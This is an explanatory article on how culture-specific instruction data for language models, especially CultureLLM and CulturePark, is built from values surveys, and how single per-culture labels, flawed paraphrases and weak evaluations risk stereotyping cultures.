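# Culture-specific instruction data for language models, and the risk of stereotyping cultures

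## What is culture-specific instruction data, and why is it made?

Culture-specific instruction data is training material for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer a model should give to reflect the values, norms or knowledge of a named culture. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from an international opinion survey. One prompt asks whether, on the whole, men make better political leaders than women do. The desired answer is "Strongly agree" in the data for Arabic culture and "Disagree" in the data for English-speaking culture.

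Training on the Arabic pair makes a model more likely to answer "Strongly agree" to this question and to others like it. The Arabic answer is an average over respondents in Jordan and Iraq, and the pair leaves out how much their answers varied. Researchers make this data because models otherwise tend to answer everyone from one mostly Western default. But the data carries its own risk, because a single answer now represents people in two countries who disagree with one another.

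In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, which follows, they train it on prompts paired with good answers to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, including training on cultural pairs. Developers can fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. One model can then carry a separate adapter for each culture. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *C-Mining* (2026) used to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 50,000 synthetic pairs.

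### The survey behind much of the data

Much of this research depends on the World Values Survey (WVS), in which interviewers repeatedly ask national samples the same questions about religion, family, work, politics and trust. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries, according to *Clash of Languages* (2026). For each question, researchers compute a response distribution, which is the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer. A value of 0.62 on "agree" means that 62% of the people who gave a substantive answer agreed (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, 2026).

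The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a well-known chart, also uses ten of the survey's indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people and the acceptability of abortion. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values. Each country's point on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

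The WVS has known weaknesses. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that it has been public for decades, so models have very likely memorised its questions and results. They also cite Alemán and Woods, who warn that its value scales do not measure quite the same thing in every country and can be compared safely only among rich post-industrial democracies. This is a problem here because the survey is mainly used to represent people outside those countries.

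### Whose answers a model gives by default

When a model is asked for an opinion and no country is named, its answer will resemble some populations' answers more than others'. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement of this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They put the ten map questions to five OpenAI models, the newest of which, in a later revision, was GPT-4o, and placed the models on the map among 107 countries and territories. All five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map's scale, compared with 4.10 for Jordan.

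OpenAI has long since replaced those models, but newer models still lean the same way. Wightman and colleagues compared ten of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions in English, twenty times each and with no persona, and took the most frequent answer to each question. They then scored how closely every model matched every respondent. The score for a single question is 1 − |*a* − *b*|/*R*, where *a* is the person's answer, *b* is the model's, and *R* is the number of answer options; the overall score is the average over questions. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest, with scores 0.09 apart. On a five-point question, that is a little under half a step per answer, a modest difference for any one answer but a consistent one across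 the questionnaire.

The same study found that, within Europe, people with doctorates, comfortable incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models than people without them. Protestants were closer than Orthodox Christians, and Muslims were further below the average than any other group. Reweighting each country's sample to the same social mix barely changed the differences between countries, so differences in schooling or income don't fully explain the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Calling the models "Western" is too coarse, because they lean towards well-off, educated and secular people as well as towards the north and west of the continent.

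It is also unclear whether the default is American, though people often assume it is. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a different questionnaire, the Values Survey Module of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose 24 questions yield six scores per country, such as individualism and deference to hierarchy. When no country was named, five of their eight models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 among them) came out nearest to the United States. But they compared only six countries, and the only other Western one was France, so a model whose values resembled Finland's could not have been matched to Finland. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the United States sits closer to the survival end of the WVS map than Australia and the Nordic countries do. Two of the eight models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came out nearest to Iran, which is hard to explain. *Calibrated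 to Whom?* (2026) mentions that earlier researchers, using the same questionnaire, also found an exception in GPT-4, whose answers were closer to Chinese values than to American ones.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate people from particular countries, rather than how they answer by default. The researchers told ten models to answer Hofstede's questions as "an average person" from each of 20 countries, and the answers for all 20 bunched together near the middle of nearly every scale. India had the smallest error of any country, but only because real Indian scores are close to the world average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's real distance from the average by the models' error for that country. A model that gave the world-average answer for every country would score exactly 1.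 The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13, and Bangladesh came last at 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so the models did worse on most countries than if they had always given the world average. The United States was the only country they portrayed with much success.

The tendency to choose middle answers also affects the scores for default answers. In the European study, the two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that tend to pick the midpoint of the scale. A distance score rewards this because a middling answer is never very far from anybody's. Wightman and colleagues found that this habit mostly could not explain their pattern across groups, but a high score by itself may reflect cautious answers rather than a particular affinity with any group. Forced-choice answers are also open to a more basic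 doubt. *Calibrated to Whom?* reports from earlier work that they can differ from what the same model writes freely, and can change with small changes in the prompt.

With those reservations, the evidence for unequal treatment is good, and it covers how well models imitate people from different countries as well as the models' default answers. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models predict the response distributions of 2,420 subgroups in 59 countries and compared the predictions with WVS responses. The models were more accurate for people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries.

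Part of the reason may be what models train on after pretraining. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 5.6 million samples from widely used datasets as culture-related or not. The culture-related share was 65% in a large multilingual pretraining set, 12% in an instruction-tuning set and under 1% in a set for training reasoning, because mathematics and code fill the later stages. The percentages are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, but a fall from 65% to under 1% hardly depends on borderline cases. The fall also reflects a choice of data, since the share was 68% in the Aya dataset, whose instructions came from volunteers in many countries. These counts cannot prove that the shortage causes the lean, but they show a gap that culture-specific instruction data could fill.

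### Knowing, believing and judging

Papers on "cultural alignment" often run together three aims that call for different data.

Some culture-specific instruction data teaches facts and customs, where an answer can be right or wrong. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (Yoo, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turned South Korea's social studies curriculum into 34,100 questions with answers. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge by having models write short scenes, such as a person from China eating dinner, and counting the specific dishes, books or garments that belong to the country.

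A second aim is to give a population's opinions. The pair about political leaders is an example, since it has a distribution of answers and no right one. A third aim is to judge cases by local standards, such as whether a comment counts as offensive in Turkey or in Korea. Li and colleagues trained their models on opinions but tested them mainly on such judgements, on the theory that attitudes and behaviour are linked.

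These aims can conflict. In *Methodology of Adapting Large English Language Models for Specific Cultural Contexts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 3 to Chinese in two stages, first for general knowledge and then for "safety and values". The first stage raised accuracy on a Chinese test of general abilities from 8.7% to 44.5%. The second improved the model's recognition of risky content but lowered the general score by about a point, and the score on the test's task-planning part from 24% to 14%. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) also found that training only on World Values Survey (WVS) answers can interfere with a model's factual knowledge. A single cultural score would hide such trade-offs, so some newer work, such as *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026), reports knowledge, values and norms separately.

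The distinction also matters for stereotyping. The date of a Korean holiday is the same for every Korean, but opinions about filial duty vary, so training a model to give such an opinion risks stereotyping Koreans.

### Why fine-tune at all?

A persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with a stated nationality, age, sex or other attributes, is an alternative that needs no training. Sometimes it works very well. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordanian values fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the same instruction for Finland increased the distance to Finnish values from 0.20 to 2.43. Across the five models they tested, persona prompts improved the match for 71–81% of countries and had no effect or made it worse for the rest.

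Newer models still have this problem. Luther and Brown found that persona prompts brought seven of eight models closer to their targets overall, but every model told to be French ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their answers so much from country to country that they "appear to have moved too far". Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to four models and measured the distance from each country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A persona prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance only from 0.344 to 0.313. The distance could not have reached zero, because the model gives one reply and a country's people give many. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer reduced the distance further, to 0.270.

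That last result bears on the usual argument for fine-tuning, made by Li and colleagues and later by Sahu and colleagues, that prompts cannot draw out knowledge a model never acquired, which is most likely for cultures with little text online. Where the model predicts better than it role-plays, however, it evidently had knowledge that the role-play failed to use. The shortfall therefore comes partly from missing knowledge and partly from how the model is prompted. The gaps are not always confined to non-Western cultures. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university, describes a test in which GPT-4o took on Indian, Mexican and American personas and picked out culture-bound passages in book reviews. Only about half of its picks were correct, and it did equally badly for all three countries.

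An alternative to instruction data is to pretrain a model on local text, but few communities have enough money or text to do so. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one such project, India's BharatGen, whose researchers built a 2.9-billion-parameter model from scratch with a quarter of its training data in Indian languages. Even a model that is fluent in a local language may not reflect local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested models made for India on values and everyday practices and concluded that they lack cultural alignment.

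Fine-tuning falls between the two in cost, much closer to the cheaper one. Llama 3's pretraining used more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang and colleagues' knowledge stage used about 100,000 examples and took 15.67 hours on 32 graphics processors, and Li and colleagues put the cost of one of their cultural models at six dollars. The low cost explains much of fine-tuning's popularity, but the method may not suit the problem. The MBZUAI researchers call it a stopgap that cannot scale to the world's variety, and would rather have models notice cultural differences and ask about them.

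### What stands in for a culture

A dataset cannot contain a culture itself, so researchers use a measurable proxy, usually a country or a language. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the word. Instead, the papers defined it implicitly through the data they used. Of 90 papers, 37 used a region, 35 a language and 17 both. These are demographic proxies, which identify a group of people. Other papers used semantic proxies, which identify a subject, such as food or etiquette. The most common semantic proxy was "emotions and values", which 25 of 55 papers dealt with, while the review found no studies of kinship or notions of time.

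Adilazuarda and colleagues accept the use of proxies, since nobody can measure culture directly, but ask researchers to state which proxy they use. They also borrow a distinction from anthropology between thin and thick descriptions. A thin description is an outsider's report that people of type X believe Y, and "Arabic culture: strongly agree" is an extreme example. A thick description adds the people's own account of why they believe it, and in what circumstances.

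Country is the better supported of the two common proxies, but it leaves out a lot. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how closely each European matched a given model. Country of residence alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. This was at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. On just the 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most models. A nation's politics and media may shape its people's opinions on public questions more than their personal values.

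Language is a less reliable proxy for culture. Prompting a model in Thai, for example, does not reliably produce answers that reflect Thai culture. Spanish is spoken in both Mexico and Argentina, and Li and colleagues averaged the two. *Clash of Languages* grouped 16 languages by the political position that models treated as neutral in each, and compared the groups with Samuel Huntington's map of civilisations. Across 330 ways of running the comparison, the median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to show more cultural knowledge when prompted in English than in other languages.

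### Ways to get a group wrong

Stereotyping means applying a generalisation about a group to its members regardless of the evidence about each individual. Three other errors concern groups as a whole, and people easily confuse them with stereotyping and with one another. An invented example shows how the four differ.

Suppose a survey asks, on a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly grown children are obliged to live near their parents. In country A, half the people answer 4 and half answer 8, for an average of 6. In country B, half answer 2 and half answer 6, for an average of 4. The two averages differ by 2 points, and each person's answer is also 2 points from their own country's average. Now suppose a model answers the question many times for each country, again with half its answers on each number shown.

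| | Country A | Country B | Gap between averages | Distance from own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4 and 8 | 2 and 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Within-culture compression | 5 and 7 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Between-culture erasure | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Between-culture exaggeration | 5 and 9 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Compression and exaggeration | always 7 | always 3 | 4 | 0 |

In within-culture compression, the model's answers for members of one culture vary less than those members' real answers, though the averages may be accurate. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off of this kind, in which answers become less diverse as alignment improves. In between-culture erasure, the answers for different cultures are more alike than the real ones, even if each country keeps its full range of disagreement. In between-culture exaggeration, the answers for different cultures are further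 apart than the real ones. The last row is the caricature most people worry about, in which everyone in A is devoted to their parents and nobody in B is.

Stereotyping can occur without any of these. Suppose a model reproduces country A's real answers exactly, and a user from A has written that she moved overseas at twenty and thinks children owe their parents no such thing. If the model still treats her as equally likely to answer 4 or 8, it is stereotyping her. A model that predicts 7 for anyone from A about whom it knows nothing else, but changes its prediction to 4 after she explains her views, compresses the range of answers in her country but does not stereotype her.

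A study's ability to detect these errors depends on what its researchers record. Sukiennik and colleagues set their models to give the most predictable answer each time and averaged three runs, so they could detect erasure between countries but not compression within them. Researchers who average over many questions can also miss erasure and exaggeration, because a model that shrinks the gap between two countries on religion and widens it on work may show no error on average.

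## How does a survey become training data?

CultureLLM, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, takes its answers from respondents to the World Values Survey and uses GPT-4 only to reword the questions. In CulturePark, a later system from the same group, language models also write the opinions.

### From 50 questions to 500

The seventh wave of the survey has 294 questions, and Li and colleagues picked 50 of them by hand as seeds. They wanted to cover as many topics as possible and keep only questions that a language model could answer clearly. They consulted cultural experts and language models about the choice. The seeds cover seven topics: social values, migration, security, science and technology, religious values, ethical values, and politics.

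Many of these questions ask about local conditions rather than values. Seven ask how often crimes and disturbances such as robberies, street fights and drug sales occur in the respondent's neighbourhood, and nine ask how elections work in the respondent's country, for instance whether officials count the votes fairly. Together these make up about a third of the seeds. A model does not live in a neighbourhood, so it has no local conditions to report. Training it to give the "Arabic" answer about robberies comes close to teaching a stereotype directly, because it associates Arabic speakers with a particular level of crime.

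The researchers turned each question into a multiple-choice prompt with numbered options, such as 1 for "Strongly agree" up to 4 for "Strongly disagree", and told the model to choose only one. They paired each prompt with one answer per culture.

Fifty pairs are too few for reliable fine-tuning. Li and colleagues therefore added new wordings of the survey's questions and kept its answers fixed, a four-step procedure they call semantic data augmentation. They did not ask GPT-4 to invent more questions and opinions because they expected it to reproduce the cultural bias they wanted to correct.

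1. GPT-4 writes several sentences that have the same meaning as the original question but a different structure.
2. BERT, an older Google language model, converts the original and each paraphrase into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A program compares the two lists, *z* and *z′*, by their cosine similarity, *z*·*z′* / (‖*z*‖‖*z′*‖), which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. It discards any paraphrase that does not score above 0.8. Five paraphrases per question remain.
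3. A standard language-processing toolkit finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each paraphrase and replaces them with blanks, which makes a template.
4. GPT-4 suggests synonyms that fit the context, the program fills in some of them at random, and the similarity filter runs again. Each template yields two finished sentences.

The total is 50 questions × 5 templates × 2 sentences, or 500 generated examples per culture, on top of the 50 originals. The paper follows one question through all the stages:

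| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Survey question | A statement that making their parents proud has been one of the speaker's "main goals in life" |
| A paraphrase by GPT-4 | "Making my parents dignified has always been one of my primary objectives in life" |
| Another paraphrase by GPT-4 | "The goal to bring vanity to my parents", followed by words to the effect that this has been central to the speaker's life |
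| Template made from the "vanity" paraphrase | The ___ to bring ___ to my parents has been a ___ life ___ of mine |
| Two finished sentences | One has "goal" and "pride" in the first two blanks; the other has "hope" and "vanity" |

If a culture's answer to the original question is "Agree", that answer now appears eleven times in the training data, once for the original and once for each of the ten new versions.

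The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model for each of nine cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. For culture *d*, they looked for the model

*f*\* = argmin over *f* of E[ ℓ( *f*(*x*), *y*ᵈ ) ],

where *x* is a question in any of its wordings, *y*ᵈ is the one answer assigned to the culture, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's reply departs from that answer. The questions are identical for all nine cultures, and only *y*ᵈ changes.

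Li and colleagues also trained a single model, CultureLLM-One, on all nine sets. Because the same question had conflicting answers across the sets, they began each example with a sentence identifying its culture, such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well."

All the training text is in English. Models trained on translations into the local languages did worse, perhaps because the base model, GPT-3.5, was strongest in English.

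### What one answer leaves out

To assign one answer to each culture, Li and colleagues defined cultures by language, partly because most of the available tests are labelled by language, though they stress that language is only a part of culture. They used answers from the United States to represent English. For Arabic, they averaged the Jordanian and Iraqi answers after checking by hand that these were reasonably consistent. They suggested that future work train separate models where answers diverge widely.

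The training pair gives "Disagree" as the American answer to the statement that men make better political leaders. In World Values Survey (2024) figures from 2017 interviews in the United States, 1,325 of the 2,581 people who gave a substantive answer chose that option, so the label leaves out 49% of them. Most of these people disagreed strongly, and for them the label is wrong only about strength of opinion. But 16% agreed with the statement, and the training pair does not record their view.

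For Arabic the answer is "Strongly agree", and we can judge roughly how many people that leaves out from the previous wave of the survey. On the scale from 1 ("Strongly agree") to 4, the mean answer was 1.65 in Jordan in 2014, with a standard deviation of 0.86, and 1.78 in Iraq in 2013, with a standard deviation of 0.83 (World Values Survey, 2021).

These two numbers narrow down the share of people who strongly agreed. For an answer *x*, the product (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) equals 2 if the person chose either extreme and 0 if they chose one of the middle options. Its average is therefore twice the share of extreme answers, and one can compute it from the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

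share of extreme answers = (σ² + μ² − 5μ + 6) / 2.

This comes to 60% in Jordan and 47% in Iraq. Similar arithmetic with (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) shows that at most 8% of Jordanians and 9% of Iraqis can have strongly disagreed. So 52–60% of Jordanians and 39–47% of Iraqis strongly agreed. A "Strongly agree" label would have left out 40–48% of the Jordanians and more than half of the Iraqis.

CultureLLM's labels come from the following wave, and opinion may have shifted by then. Arab Barometer, a separate survey of Arab countries, asked people in 2021–22 whether they agreed with a nearly identical statement. The Middle East Institute reports that 66% agreed in Jordan and 69% in Iraq, so about a third in each country did not.

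"Strongly agree" is also more extreme than the average of the two earlier means, which is 1.72 and rounds to 2, or "Agree". The later wave may have been more one-sided, or Li and colleagues may have used the most common answer for this item.

Averaging also has a problem, which is clearer in another of the 50 seeds, the statement that men make better business executives than women. The table gives the seventh-wave answers to both statements as percentages.

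| Men make better... | Country | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| political leaders | United States | 3.5 | 12.2 | 51.0 | 32.7 |
| political leaders | Egypt | 45.6 | 35.6 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| political leaders | Lebanon | 15.0 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| business executives | Jordan | 29.0 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| business executives | Iraq | 39.7 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 12.3 |

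In the World Values Survey (2023), answers to the question about business executives average 2.26 in Jordan and 2.08 in Iraq. The joint average is 2.17, so a label made by rounding it would be "Agree". But only 27% of Jordanians and 25% of Iraqis gave that answer. The most common answer was "Disagree" in Jordan and "Strongly agree" in Iraq.

Answers from other Arabic-speaking countries don't count toward the label, although Li and colleagues list the Arabic model's territory as the Middle East. The World Values Survey found that 81% of Egyptians agreed at least to some degree with the statement about political leaders. In Lebanon, a small majority disagreed, and only 15% chose the answer that the Arabic model learns.

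The missing dissent is also spread unevenly through the population. The Middle East Institute reports that women in every country Arab Barometer covers have increasingly rejected the statement since 2006. Opinion can also change quickly enough to make a label from one wave of interviews out of date within a few years. According to Arab Barometer's seventh-wave gender report, disagreement rose from 26% in 2011 to 58% in 2021 in Tunisia, and from 9% in 2011 to 30% in 2022 in Egypt.

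Even the American label depends on how the interviewers asked the question. The Newcomb Institute's *Biased Beliefs May Be Impeding U.S. Women's Progress in Political Leadership* found that about 12% of US adults agreed with the statement in 2024, close to the WVS figure. But only 48% disagreed, compared with 84% in the WVS, and 40% did neither. The WVS offers no middle option, which may push people without a firm view to pick a side.

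A model trained on a single label cannot recover any of this. Fine-tuning normally minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. If *q*ₖ is the model's probability for option *k* and the label is option *c*, the loss is −log *q*_c, which is lowest when *q*_c equals 1. An American model that minimised this loss would therefore answer "Disagree" every time.

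If the data instead contained the answers of individual respondents, in the proportions *p*ₖ found by the survey, the average loss would be −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ, which is lowest when *q*ₖ = *p*ₖ for every option. The ideal model would answer "Disagree" 51% of the time and "Agree" 12% of the time, as Americans did. Training on single labels therefore optimizes for within-culture compression, whether or not anyone intends it. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the amount of compression has to be measured.

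### When a paraphrase changes the question

The similarity filter should ensure that the old answer still fits each new wording, but the "vanity" example shows that it can fail. Wanting to make one's parents proud is widely admired, while few people would endorse wanting to bring them vanity. The reworded sentence still passed the filter, and Li and colleagues print it as an example of success.

The failure occurs partly because the "pride" and "vanity" versions share nearly all their words, so their embeddings are bound to be similar. Embeddings also tend to place words close together when people use them in similar contexts, and "pride" and "vanity" often appear together. A threshold of 0.8 on whole sentences will catch a paraphrase that goes off topic, but it is much less likely to catch one wrong word, which can reverse the answer to an opinion question.

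Ratings suggest that most of the paraphrases avoid such slips. Li and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 100 pairs of original and generated sentences from 1 (definitely not the same meaning) to 5 (perfectly the same). The average rating was 4.60 from people, 4.99 from GPT-4, which had written the generated sentences, and 4.93 from Gemini Pro.

But the raters were students or graduates aged 22 to 26, chosen for their exposure to English, and they judged only whether two sentences meant roughly the same. The training data has to meet a stricter standard: a person who agrees with the first sentence would also agree with the second. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask people from the nine cultures whether they agreed with the new wordings and compare their answers with the survey's.

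The wording errors probably do less damage than the labels. A bad paraphrase affects only one of a question's eleven versions, and the other ten can outweigh it, but a label that leaves out half the population is repeated in all eleven.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 existing datasets with 68,607 examples. Nearly all the tests require a yes-or-no judgement on a piece of text, such as whether a tweet is offensive, hateful, threatening or spam. These are "content moderation tasks", as Li and colleagues call them in their conference slides. None of the datasets covers what people in a culture believe about family or work.

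The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, such as offensive and not offensive. A category's F1 score combines the share of texts assigned to it by the model that belong there with the share of the category's texts that the model finds.

The nine culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and did about as well as GPT-4. The percentages appear to be points on a 100-point scale, since the paper describes an increase in the average score from 0.427 to 0.483 in an extra test on Greek as 5.6%. Newer models have long since replaced all the models compared, so the results are evidence of whether the method worked in 2023 but can't show whether a current model would benefit from it.

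Their models also scored 7.94% higher than GPT-3.5 given a Wikipedia passage about each culture. This was a weak baseline because the Spanish passage describes Spain, although the survey answers came from Mexico and Argentina, and the Portuguese passage describes Portugal, although the test comments are largely Brazilian.

The models did best on the English, Chinese and Spanish tests, while the Korean model hardly improved on GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the base models' training data included little about Korean culture. The choice of tests may also have contributed, since one of the datasets listed under Korean consists of English-language Reddit posts.

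The unified model beat GPT-3.5 by a little over four points, about half the gain of the separate models. On Korean it scored 0.561, against 0.646 for the dedicated Korean model. The researchers think the data from different cultures may interfere. This is plausible because the unified model's training data pairs the same question with up to nine different answers, distinguished only by an opening sentence.

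The researchers removed parts of the method in turn to find out which ones mattered, a procedure called ablation. Training on the 50 survey questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, including the Korean ones. Adding GPT-4's paraphrases improved most results, and adding the synonym step improved them further. The researchers also varied the amount of generated data, using 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. Most scores rose up to 500, and all were lower at 1,000.

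Li and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on anything else. That fits how the data is made, because there are only 50 answers per culture however many sentences GPT-4 writes. With 1,000 generated examples, each answer appears about twenty times. The researchers measured the diversity of the new data as the average distance from each generated example to its nearest original, and found that it peaked at 500 examples. But the generated examples can differ from the originals only in wording, so a higher score doesn't mean they add information about the culture.

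The method helped another base model, Meta's Llama 2, only slightly, raising its average score from 0.391 to 0.409. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no test and somewhat less on an unbalanced one, so it isn't clear that Llama 2 did better than guessing either before or after the training. The training did little harm to other abilities. Llama 2's score on a set of school mathematics problems stayed at 56.8, and its average on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 51.2 to 53.3.

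The gains may have little to do with culture. The tests required a verdict with no explanation. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often discussed several points of view or replied that it could not judge a sentence without its context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a definite opinion. Several hundred examples of picking one option from a list would train a model to give definite answers, whichever culture the examples came from, and that alone could raise its score.

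Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on another culture's answers in the same format and checking whether the gain disappears. Comparing CultureLLM with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro cannot separate them, and neither can the ablation, because every trained version in it learned the same answers. Other researchers have since re-tested CultureLLM's data.

In one test with longer answers, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 65 open-ended questions on the same seven topics as the seeds. For each question, they used Gemini Pro to pick whichever reply, GPT-3.5's or CultureLLM's, was "more socially aligned" with the culture. The score was CultureLLM's wins minus GPT-3.5's, divided by 65. CultureLLM won in eight cultures, with scores from 0.215 for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to 0.615 for Korean, and lost narrowly in Turkish, at −0.062.

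Korean had the largest margin here but almost no gain on the moderation tests, while Spanish, one of the best on those tests, had one of the smallest margins. If both tests measured how well a model had learned a culture, one would expect their results to agree more closely.

Using Gemini Pro as the judge is another weakness. CultureLLM had just outperformed it on the supposedly cultural tests, and nobody from the nine cultures checked its verdicts. If the judge has learned a stereotype of Arabic culture, it will rate the reply that fits the stereotype higher. GPT-3.5 often presents several sides, which Li and colleagues regard as unhelpful, and this would count against it even where people in the culture are divided.

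### Do opinions predict judgements about offensive speech?

Li and colleagues cite the theory of attitude-behaviour consistency, from a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, to connect survey opinions with judgements about insults and spam. They summarise the theory as a strong relationship between what people think and what they do. The chapter's title, "Direct experience and attitude-behavior consistency", suggests that the strength of this relationship depends on direct experience.

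Even if a person's attitude to something strongly predicts how that person acts towards it, CultureLLM depends on much more than this link. Li and colleagues use the average view of a national sample to predict the judgements of different people, the annotators who labelled the test data. They also use views on some subjects to predict judgements on another, since none of the 50 seeds is about what language people find offensive.

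The annotators do not always agree with each other, either. For one German collection of posts about refugees, the original researchers found people's judgements of hate speech unreliable. Two experts labelled the same 469 posts, and Li and colleagues treat each expert's labels as a separate test. Where the experts disagree, a model that is right on one test must be wrong on the other, so the model has no single "German" judgement to learn.

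The survey answers are plausibly connected to some of the tests. People who think men make better leaders may well be slower to call a sexist comment offensive, and the datasets include Spanish and Portuguese collections on misogyny. The connection is hard to see for other tests, such as spam detection. In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that survey answers about privacy and technology could help with this task because societies that value privacy might welcome stricter filters. That would be a reason to set a filter differently, but it does not help a model recognise spam.

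The main text cites this appendix for the correlation between the tests and the WVS, but the appendix consists of arguments of this kind and gives no correlation. The main text also says the appendix shows that the improvement "does not come from the seed data in WVS". Li and colleagues may mean only that the models had not seen the test questions in training. Taken literally, though, the sentence contradicts the method's premise that the models improve because of the survey's answers.

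The premise could be tested with the existing datasets. If a culture's attitudes drive the gains, the gains should be larger for misogyny and homophobia, where the seeds about women and same-sex couples are relevant, than for spam. Similar gains on both would suggest that the models had mostly learned to answer in the required form.

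## What happens when models play members of a culture to write the data?

CultureLLM's training pairs give a culture's answer without reasons, because the survey recorded none. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the reasons by having a language model act out conversations between people from different cultures. Each speaker still defends a position taken from the survey, but the model writes the arguments.

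### Lily and Abdul

GPT-3.5 plays both speakers in every CulturePark conversation. One is always Lily, an American who leads the discussion. The other is a "delegate" from one of eight cultures, such as Abdul or Fatima for Arabic culture and Joon or Haeun for Korean culture. They speak English because, according to the paper, models role-play best in English.

Each conversation starts from a seed, a survey question paired with a culture's answer. Li and colleagues took 4,100 seeds from the World Values Survey and the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The number of seeds per culture ranged from 250 for Chinese to 650 for Bengali. The seeds become training data in four steps.

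1. The opening prompt describes the setting, asks the question and states the answer that Abdul's culture gave. It tells both speakers to stay in line with their cultures' views.
2. The speakers talk for several turns. Left alone, they soon repeat themselves, so in some conversations the program adds further questions, such as whether anything else in Abdul's culture relates to the topic.
3. GPT-4 extracts Abdul's opinions and compares each one with the survey answer. It keeps opinions that follow from the answer and drops irrelevant ones. It rewrites opinions that contradict the answer and checks them again.
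4. A program converts the remaining opinions into embeddings and sorts them into at most ten groups of similar opinions, using a standard method called k-means clustering. It keeps one opinion from each group, chosen at random.

The result is 41,000 training pairs, exactly ten per seed. Li and colleagues say each pair comes from a separate dialogue, but their published algorithm can take ten opinions from one dialogue, so there may be closer to 4,100 dialogues.

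The seed about making one's parents proud, which CultureLLM also used, shows what the method adds. Abdul strongly agrees and calls fulfilling his parents' expectations a duty and an honour. Lily respects this but puts her own happiness first. GPT-4 takes Abdul's side of the conversation and extracts the sentence "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". In the training pair, this becomes a first-person answer: "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success."

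### How Li and colleagues tested CulturePark

The researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 for each culture and tested the models in three ways. The first was content moderation, with 41 datasets and 48,895 texts of the kind used for CultureLLM. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five cultures and came close in the other three. Li and colleagues also report the average F1 score after each stage of the method for four cultures.

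| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| The same, checked against the survey | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
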